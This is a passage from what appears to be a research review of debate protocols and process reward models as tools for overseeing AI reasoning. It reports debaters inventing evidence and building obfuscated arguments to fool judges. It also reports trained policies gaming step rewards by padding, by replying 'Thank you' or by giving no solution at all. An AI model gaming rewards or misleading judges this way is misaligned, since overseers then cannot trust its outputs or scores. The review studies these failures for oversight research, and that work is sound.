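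Two solutions might give different causes for cold air, one a stuck valve and the other a faulty sensor. In a single round, the debaters name the rule and the query that would distinguish the two explanations. An oracle, here a program containing the field's written rules, runs the query and settles the dispute, so persuasive language does not affect the result.

Errors were much more common in steps on which the solutions disagreed. The oracle found them in 42.5% to 46.1% of disputed steps, compared with 7.2% to 10.6% of similar steps on which the solutions agreed. After training, the small model's entire chain of reasoning was correct in 82.1% of cases on average, compared with 71.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on these tasks. When the same small model was trained only on final answers, 73.1% of its conclusions were right, but only 32.2% of its chains were.

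On ventilation faults, replacing the oracle with the model's votes lowered the share of correct chains by 13.9 points, and replacing it with a learned PRM lowered it by 4.4 points. Having a program write the queries for the same disputed steps lowered it by 4.8 points. This 4.8-point drop is the best measure of what the debate itself added, and it is smaller than the 13.9-point benefit of using the oracle instead of the model's votes.

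The oracle can also abstain when it can't decide between the two claims. Neither side then gets a reward, which avoids training on a guess, and the system later creates a new problem that includes the missing evidence. This works only for disputes that more evidence can settle. Every step has to fit a fixed format, so the method can't handle vague wording or different standards of proof. Each field also needed 58 to 186 rules and 28 to 62 hours of expert work.

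### When debate makes judgments worse

Without an oracle, debaters can mislead the judge or each other. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) tested how well pairs of models found mistakes in other models' responses. If a judge had always sided with whichever model was right, the pairs would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. In practice, four of the six pairs did worse in competitive debate than their better member did alone, by 14 to 45 points of F2, a score that gives extra weight to finding every error. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims.

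To explain this, Chen and colleagues model the judge's belief in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. Each message m from a debater adds

log( P(m | claim is true) / P(m | claim is false) )

Suppose a judge gives a step a 50% chance of being correct. If the opponent calls every step "fundamentally flawed", the objection is equally likely for correct and wrong steps, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 0 and the judge's estimate stays at 50%. Now suppose the opponent produces a convincing counterexample for 60% of wrong steps and only 5% of correct ones. A counterexample then lowers the chance that the step is correct to about 8%. If the opponent fails to find one, the chance rises to about 70%.

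The paper proves that competition alone doesn't guarantee informative messages. In the worst case, each debater argues the same way whatever the truth is, and even an ideal judge does no better than without them. A real judge can do worse by believing them. The opponent's point about x = 0 in version B is more useful than a confident tone because the judge can check it by substituting 0.

When debaters in the same study tried to reach a consensus instead, strong models gave up correct judgments to agree with weaker ones. The best results came from asking the debaters to add missing evidence and concede each other's valid points, while a program checked that their quotations were exact. This was the only form of debate in the main comparison that beat the better single model on average.

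Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, also found that models abandon correct answers. They put models in groups of three, without a judge. Each model answered a question, then read the others' reasoning and revised its answer over two rounds. The majority answer became the group's answer. On commonsense questions, all ten groups did worse after discussion than they would have by voting on their first answers. On GSM8K, six of the ten improved.

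In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on a broad knowledge test. All the models in the study were small or inexpensive and dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may be better at keeping correct answers. The design is also quite different from a debate before a judge, because the models that hear the arguments also make the decision.

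### How much of the evidence concerns ambiguous steps

Very little of it does. Most of these studies use tasks with definite answers, so that the researchers can measure whether debate helped. Elasky and colleagues even dropped several datasets because the labels were unreliable. The methods also differ in what they do when a dispute has no clear answer:

| Study | What the models dispute | Who decides | What happens in an unclear case |
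|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xiong | One step | A model judge | The judge must pick a side and give a confidence |
| Chen and colleagues (self-play critic) | One step with a planted error | Success rates of continuations | The game leaves the step out |
| Elasky and colleagues | A whole answer | A model judge | The judge must accept or reject |
| Kenton and colleagues | A final answer | Eight votes by a model judge | The votes may split, and so does the reward |
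| Zhang and colleagues (CoEvo) | Conflicting steps | A program with written rules | Neither side gets a reward |

Only Zhang and Xiong say that their method handles ambiguous steps, but they instruct the judge that "there is a true, correct answer" and that it must decide. The judge can indicate uncertainty only by giving a low confidence score. The published training loss includes a label for each step but doesn't show how the confidence score is used, so a label given with low confidence may count as much as one given with high confidence.

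A direct test would use steps that several human annotators had disagreed on, such as the borderline answers that Jacovi and colleagues set aside. Before and after a debate, the judge would give a confidence that each step is correct. If annotators had missed a fact, the debate should move the judge toward the right verdict, but if they had applied different standards, the confidence should stay near 50%. If a debate raised the confidence to 85% on a step where standards differed, the resulting label would hide the disagreement, even if a policy trained on such labels got more final answers right.

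## Recursive debate and the problem of hidden flaws

In the debates described so far, the judge rules on one step or one answer after reading both sides. A long argument can be too much for a judge to read, so in a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to challenge, and the first debater then splits that one. This continues until the judge has only one small step to judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. The debater who makes the claims is usually called Alice, and the challenger is called Bob.

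### Finding a wrong step by halving

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a version of recursive debate for any computation that runs in steps. Alice states the result, then the state of the computation at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error. Bob names a half that does, Alice gives the state at its midpoint, and they repeat this on smaller and smaller parts of the computation.

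Suppose Alice has to start with 1 and double it eight times. The correct answer is 256, but at the sixth doubling she writes 62 instead of 64 and ends with 248.

| Round | Disputed part | Alice's midpoint | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1 to 248 in eight steps | 16 | Second |
| 2 | From 16 to 248 in four steps | 62 | First |
| 3 | From 16 to 62 in two steps | 32 | Second |

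The judge now only has to check whether doubling 32 gives 62. Alice can't avoid this by giving a different midpoint, because one of the halves would still be wrong.

A computation of T steps takes about log₂ T rounds, so eight steps take three rounds and a million take about 20. The judge checks that each midpoint is a possible state and then checks one step. The debaters do far more work because each has to run the whole computation. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the judge does little work and the honest debater does only slightly more than it would take to solve the problem. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

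Each state has to include everything that later steps use. For the division step in solving x² = 5x, the state in version A includes the assumption that x is not 0, while the state in version B doesn't. A judge who sees the state and the division can therefore rule on the step without reading the rest of the solution.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) finds that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits when the input is a million bits long, although the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

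### Unclear statements and divided judges

A debater can make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy called cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater at the time of each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer.

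Bob could settle the dispute over version B by asking Alice's copy whether "giving x = 5" meant every solution or only every nonzero one. If the copy answers "every solution", the division is the first error. If it answers "every nonzero solution", the error is in the last line.

Cross-examination doesn't help when people understand a step but disagree about it. For these cases, the 2023 paper has Alice predict what share of people would accept a judgment. In its example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She predicts that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, the judge asks the raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. A step that annotators disagree about then has a definite correct answer, the share of them who would accept it.

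The method requires that small errors in these shares have little effect on the final result. It also requires many raters. If an error in the shares can change the chance of a given result by no more than the size of that error, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. This number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is far too large for the formula to be practical as written.

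### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Halving works because Bob can run the computation and see which half is wrong. It requires an argument that the debaters can write out in steps a person could check, which may be much longer than the reasoning an AI system used. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, explains why recursion looks attractive here. Suppose an argument has 1,000 large steps, and each stands for 1,000 smaller steps that a person could check. Writing out all the smaller steps takes a million steps. If Bob challenges one large step and Alice expands only that one, they write out 2,000 steps, counting the 1,000 large ones.

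But Bob has to choose the right step before seeing its expansion. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated.

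If Bob can only guess which half contains the flaw, halving is no better than picking a single step at random. In a 1,024-step argument with one bad step, he has a 1/2 chance of picking the correct half in each of ten rounds, so his chance of reaching the bad step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Random checks do badly whenever one flaw is enough to ruin the argument. The table is for an argument with 100 necessary subclaims and a judge who initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw.

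| Subclaims checked | Chance of finding the flaw | Judge's confidence if all checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 51% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 95 | 95% | 95% |

After five successful checks, the judge still knows almost nothing about whether the argument is correct. If the false argument had 20 flaws, the same five checks would find at least one 68% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments for which random checking would work, either because they are short or because they fail only if many steps are wrong. If there were enough computation to check every step, the debaters could write out the whole argument instead of debating it.

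Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can use a fast test to prove that the number isn't prime, so one of Alice's two claims must be false. But Bob can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors lie. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the chosen range again. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, since people know that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

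The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, the debater finds a subclaim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it isn't. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the conclusion, then defends it with further subclaims of the same kind. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several substantial false claims, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

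Honest arguments can look much the same. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written. The honest side could often win on an individual claim only if the judge was at least 99% confident, a level Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

### Why this matters for a PRM

A PRM can be in the same position as the judge. Suppose it gives every step of a 100-step solution a score of 0.99, but one step is wrong. The minimum score is 0.99, which suggests that the solution is correct, while the product of the scores is about 0.37, which suggests that it probably isn't. A correct solution with the same step scores would have the same minimum and product, so neither measure can distinguish the two solutions.

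The scores may even be well calibrated, since exactly one step in 100 is wrong, but they don't indicate which one. Human labels help only if the labeler can find the flaw, and in an obfuscated argument the labeler may rate every step as highly as the PRM does. A verifier that checks every step against its stated premises doesn't have to choose which steps to examine, but it still has to recognize the flaw.

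A step with a hidden flaw differs from most of the ambiguous steps discussed earlier. It looks like the other 99 steps until someone points out the error, but competent judges might then all agree that it was wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Each round has four parts:

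1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to examine further.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and Alice says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.

The rewards depend on whether Bob is consistent. In each round, the system compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by the new estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, loses if Bob was wrong in the other direction, and gets nothing after saying "about right". In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new estimates. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's, and later rounds count for more.

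In a simplified example, Alice's false argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rates each one 99% likely to be true. Because the estimates can depend on one another, Bob can do this while still implying that one subclaim is false. Suppose Alice picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, and a human then judges it. Alice gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so the average reward is

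0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying "too high" also gives an average of 0. Alice can't gain from the argument unless she knows more than Bob about where its flaw is.

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true, and Bob gives the same estimates. Bob is completely wrong about the main claim but only about one percentage point off on a typical subclaim, so an honest Alice can earn very little by pointing out the error. The protocol needs a further assumption to rule out such cases.

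### The stability assumption

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause even smaller errors about its conclusion. More exactly, if the probability of every subclaim changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. In the main theorem, ρ is 1/2.

Whether an argument is stable depends on how its parts support the conclusion. Here are two arguments with three independent subclaims:

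| What the conclusion needs | Conclusion if each subclaim is 100% likely | Conclusion if each is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims | 100% | 73% |
| At least two of the three | 100% | 97% |

In the first argument, lowering each subclaim's probability by 10 points lowers the conclusion's probability by 27 points. In the second, it lowers the conclusion's probability by only about 3 points. If 100 subclaims must all be true, lowering each to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to 37%.

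An ordinary mathematical proof is like the first argument because it depends on every step. A scientific conclusion supported by many separate studies can be more like the second, since it may still hold if one of them contains an error.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, she can secure a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to roughly what her correct answers have earned, even if the argument is unstable. The paper describes Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's.

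Suppose training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as possible. If suitable stable arguments exist for nearly all the questions, Alice will answer more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of them correctly. With ε = 0.01, that is more than 96%.

This is an average, so the judge can still reward the wrong debater on a particular question. Bob can also win without finding the flaw. That is a serious limitation for a PRM, because the debate could show that a solution deserves little trust without producing a label for the faulty step.

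The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on problems with unknown answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a million.

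Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the stability requirement the main limitation. They show how to make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence for each judgment, but the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If ten studies share a faulty measurement, a vote among them gives false confidence. A debate that relies on such votes needs outside grounds for believing the evidence is independent.

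The debaters also need similar knowledge. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving acknowledged that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### Barnes's reply

Barnes praised the mathematics in the same comments, but wrote that the result shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. For Barnes, the difficulty had always been telling a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject honest arguments too. Barnes said that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, and that the stability requirement excludes any proof in which every step must be correct.

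Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, questioned Barnes's assessment. He suggested that most people who knew about the problem should change their views significantly, unless they already understood that it affected only honest arguments.

Prover-estimator debate improves on ordinary recursive debate, where Alice can win with a false argument because Bob can't find the flaw. Alice no longer benefits from such an argument, but she may also fail to win with a true one that is unstable. This is worthwhile if accepting a false conclusion is much worse than rejecting a true one. The protocol is less useful for checking long mathematical solutions, because most of them depend on every step.

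Barnes sees two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Or a better protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would find a flaw if there were one. The proof that a primality test works is an example of such an argument, since mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge a proposed lemma.

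### How much a better protocol could help

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

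In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least one sixth of all the papers must be ones that Alice wrongly counted as support. A paper picked at random from Alice's two thirds therefore exposes an error with probability of at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Repeating the choice five times exposes an error at least 76% of the time, while five checks of an argument with one flaw among 100 necessary subclaims expose the flaw 5% of the time. The difference grows when the debate has several levels. With three levels, a single run catches the error at least 1 time in 64 if every level is like the papers example, but 1 time in a million if every level has 100 necessary subclaims and one flaw.

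Unlike the 2025 theorem, this guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. That supports Barnes's view that arguments that need every step remain a problem. Bob's own understanding of a subject might still help, but a protocol would have to use it in a way this model doesn't cover.

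Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove Bob in *How to Avoid Debate* because they doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one will be truthful. In one of their methods, a judge questions a single system and spot-checks its answers. This method works when a small share of wrong answers would not change the final result, which again excludes arguments that a single error can overturn.

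### Few experiments so far

Researchers have done little to test these ideas with language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that much of the work since the original proposal has been theoretical, and most debate experiments have only one level. An early attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate on long multiple-choice reasoning problems failed to produce the behavior the theory predicts. According to the 2026 paper on the judge's reading time, it is also not yet known whether debates between real models need as few checks as the theory suggests.

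The human debates from 2020 are still the main experimental evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in practice. Irving wrote in 2025 that later experiments lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, and hoped to see new datasets designed to expose it and more debates between people. Barnes would like such experiments to use well-trained judges who study each case closely, and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin is a much lower standard, and it encourages researchers to run many low-effort, shallow debates in which a long obfuscated argument would have little chance to develop.

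## What step scores do when they guide search and training

The damage a PRM does by misjudging an ambiguous step depends on how developers use its scores. If a sound step gets a low score, a human reader can check the step and move on. A search program drops the step and any solution that would have continued from it. In reinforcement learning, the low score makes the policy less likely to write similar steps, even on other problems.

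### Sound steps lost in search

Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. In this invented example, the policy writes four possible first steps for x² = 5x, and the search keeps two:

| First step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Divide both sides by x, giving x = 5 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Cancel one x on each side, so x = 5 | 0.78 | Yes |
| x = 0 works, because both sides are then 0 | 0.70 | No |
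| Sketch the curves y = x² and y = 5x | 0.60 | No |

The two discarded steps could have led to a full answer, but they look less like the usual way to start. Both surviving solutions have lost x = 0 and recover it only if a later step checks that case. In best-of-N, the policy would finish all four solutions before the PRM ranked them, so the PRM could also give low scores to the false last lines of the two solutions that divide by x.

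The risk grows with length, because every step gives the search another chance to drop a sound solution.

*VeriGate* gives some indirect evidence that search drops correct solutions more often on hard problems. It compares a PRM's scores for finished solutions with whether their answers were right. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but many correct solutions to harder competition problems scored low. Part of the mismatch may come from multiplying the step scores, which penalizes long solutions. The comparison also doesn't show how many of these correct solutions a search would have dropped.

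### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

In reinforcement learning, the usual credit for an action is the sum of the rewards from that point on. For step t of an n-step solution, this gives

credit = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Suppose a PRM uses context well and scores the division 0.95 in version A and 0.05 in version B. The policy then writes version B again, but first restates the equation in four slightly different ways. Each restatement is true and scores 0.95.

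| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (correct) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | 3.75 | 0.90 |
| Version B (wrong) | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Version B with padding | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.90 | 4.75 | 0.05 |

The padded wrong solution has the highest total, even though the PRM detected the bad division. A more accurate PRM wouldn't fix this, because the restatements are correct.

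Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show the same effect in *Stop Summation*, using a solution from their training runs. Its first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it judges wrong. The last column shows the credit each step receives under their remedy, which concentrates credit on the lowest-scoring steps.

| Steps | PRM scores | Credit from summing | Credit from the lowest scores |
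|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (planning) | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 | −0.14, −0.19, −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 to 9 | 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 | −0.21, −0.25, −0.08, −0.05 |

Summing step scores makes planning steps more likely and solution steps less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by update 80.

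### Crediting only the lowest score

The remedy, min-form credit assignment, treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. If step w has the lowest score, then

credit for step t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then sum as usual:

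weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, adding 20 harmless steps that each score 0.95 to version B raises its total only from 0.050 to 0.052. The table of the nine-step solution uses T = 1, which spreads the weight more evenly.

The team trained three Qwen models with min-form credit on about 8,000 MATH problems. A mixed version also checked the final answer on one problem in ten. These are average accuracies on the five problem sets:

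| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer check only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with the answer check and needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH. The last row leads with 53.3%, but most of that lead comes from nine extra correct answers on one 40-problem set. Without that set, the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average 45.3%, 45.4% and 46.0%.

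The figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes training on the PRM alone look better, since those runs later failed. Around update 270, the PRM's scores kept rising while the number of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. Such a reply contains no mistake, and a PRM that scores text from left to right can't detect that no solution will follow. Every run that used only the PRM failed this way, but the answer checks prevented this failure in the mixed runs.

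With a different baseline for comparing solutions, the policy wrote everything as one enormous step, as a policy trained on ScalePRM's verdicts also did.

Answer checks can fail too. In a mixed run with the PRM's rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. A filter that gave those solutions no reward didn't help much, because the policy began to produce kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

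Min-form credit also makes a single misjudged step more damaging. Suppose the PRM scores the sound division in version A 0.55 and every other step at least 0.90. The steps that rule out x = 0 then also get a credit of 0.55, even though they make the division valid. If the policy's other solutions factor the equation and have a lowest step score of 0.90, training will move the policy toward factoring. That is harmless here, but on a problem where only the unusual route works, the policy would learn to avoid that route.

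### Projects that gave up on step rewards

Some developers tried step rewards and dropped them. According to Cheng and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. They also cite the report on the danger of reward hacking. DeepSeek relied instead on checking final answers to teach reasoning. Min-form credit came a few months later, but Cheng and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it may not solve DeepSeek's problem at a larger scale.

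*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with much smaller models. Its problems require a long chain of deductions, and half of them have no valid answer because a premise is missing or altered, in which case the model should say so. When rewarded only for final answers, all three models learned to reply "Unknown" to every problem in the algebra set, which is right exactly half the time.

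The team tried to fix this with process rewards. They split the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit markers. The rewards came from a language-model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards gave a useful training signal on either set of problems. Plausible rewards for algebra were also very different from plausible rewards for logic.

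This result is weak evidence about trained PRMs, because the team doesn't list one among the rewards it tried and gives no scores for the failed attempts. But one of the rewards used a rule to compare intermediate values, so unreliable judges can't fully explain the failures.

The successful method added a correct worked solution to each group of attempts, so that training always had a success to compare with the failures. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 50.0% to 99.3%. The method needs a correct solution to every training problem, which the team had because a program had generated the problems.

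### Giving the answer check priority

Liu et al. and *VeriGate* both address a weakness in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems.

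VeriGate uses the PRM only in those cases. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the answer check alone determines the reward. If all attempts fail, the credit for each step is the sum of the PRM's scores from that step on. The method turns this credit into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group, as ScalePRM's training did with whole solutions.

The PRM can therefore never rank a wrong answer above a right one, though it can still discourage an unusual but sound step in a failed attempt.

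These are average accuracies for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six sets of mathematics problems, with each set counting equally:

| Reward | PRM always on | PRM only when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

GRPO with only the answer check reached 24.8%, and an improved variant reached 26.6%. Restricting when the PRM applies therefore matters much more than how its scores are converted into credit. The gains of about 20% and 12% that the paper highlights are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 with this model and by 1.6 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

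Scores from a second PRM showed how far the always-on policy had drifted. On hard problems, that policy, trained on the product of step scores, averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from the second. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies got under 2% of the answers right, so VeriGate's higher score from the second PRM didn't come with more correct answers. High-scoring wrong solutions were longer than other wrong solutions, had more steps and overused certain stock words. One began by restating the shapes in a geometry problem, a step that is unlikely to be wrong.

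VeriGate still adds up step scores, so padding could help a solution when every attempt fails. The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if all the credits in a group shift or scale together. This proof doesn't cover padding, which raises the credit only for the early steps of the padded solution.

### Using a judge only to choose what to test

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, limit the judge in another way. Their method, ProVer, trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. A language-model judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The judge gives no score. Instead, the policy continues the task eight times from just before those turns and eight times from just after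 them:

bonus = success rate after − success rate before

The bonus for the turns the judge picks is the success rate of continuations started after those turns minus the rate of continuations started before them. If the bonus is positive, training adds it to the credit for those turns. For example, if two of eight continuations succeed when started before the agent opens the right cupboard and six of eight succeed when started afterward, the bonus is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If the judge picks an irrelevant turn, the two rates should be about equal, so the bonus should be near zero.

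With so few continuations, chance still matters. If the true success rate is 50% at both points, a useless segment gets a positive bonus about 40% of the time. Because the method ignores negative results, these errors don't cancel out, and the average bonus for such a segment is about 0.10.

The tasks were household chores in a text simulator called ALFWorld, purchases in a simulated shop called WebShop, and questions that require searching documents. The table gives average success rates for Qwen models of two sizes:

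| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer uses | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Judge's verdicts used directly as credit | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The judge's choice of segment matters. With randomly chosen segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. Using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as the judge produced a stronger policy than using the full GPT-5.4 on all three tasks. The variation Jung and colleagues report comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

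### Agents: useful steps and safe steps

Whether an agent's step is correct is often irrelevant, because a correct step may make no progress on the task. For example, looking around a room is never a mistake, but an agent that only looks around will not finish the task.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, therefore score steps for progress. They use a commercial model, Jev 1.13, that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. For each action, the question is whether it made progress toward completing the task, given everything before it. The resulting method, DM-PRM, compares each probability p with the average for all attempts at the task and adds the result to the usual advantage:

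step credit = (p − average) / standard deviation

Neither the question-answering model nor the method needs any step labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy had these success rates:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

Fan and colleagues added DM-PRM to two methods that already credit individual steps separately, and the gains were only about 2 to 7 percentage points.

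The same formula backfired on WebShop at first. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low, while searching and going back score high. The agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases, so that buying itself is not penalized.

Scoring steps with a simple rule worked much worse than using the model's judgments. The rule gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier action with the same result, and 0 to everything else. The agent responded by looking around, examining objects and checking its inventory. After 60 rounds of training, it completed 11.4% of the tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each result comes from one training run.

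Some actions remain ambiguous however the question is worded. Going back to a known place may waste time or be what the task requires. When Fan and colleagues reworded the question so that such a return could also count as progress, success in new rooms fell from 82.9% to 77.1% and barely changed in familiar ones.

The model also has access to the attempt's outcome, which could bias its scores, as access to the right answer biased the verifier in Rahman and colleagues' work. Fan and colleagues found little sign of this bias on ALFWorld. The type of action explained several times as much of the variation in scores as the outcome did, and actions with no effect scored the same in successful and failed attempts.

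### Robots: the same picture at different stages

In robotics, PRM can also stand for *progress* reward model, which estimates from video how much of a task a robot has completed. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives such models tasks in which a single picture isn't enough to judge progress. For example, a robot must move each red block to a green mat and then back to where it came from. A picture of a block in the air doesn't show where the block came from or how many blocks are finished. Like the division in versions A and B, the same picture can need different scores depending on what happened before it.

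Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 120 videos. Without extra context, the models' estimates were off by an average of 16 to 31 points on a 0–100 scale, even though some of the models could use the whole history. When people supplied an instruction for the current subtask and its true position in the task, the error fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

Much of that drop comes from using the true positions. The videos have 4.6 subtasks on average, so each subtask covers about 22 points. If progress is steady, always guessing the middle of the current subtask would give an average error of about 5 points without looking at the video. When each estimate started from where the model had ended the previous subtask, instead of from the true position, the error fell by 7% to 70%.

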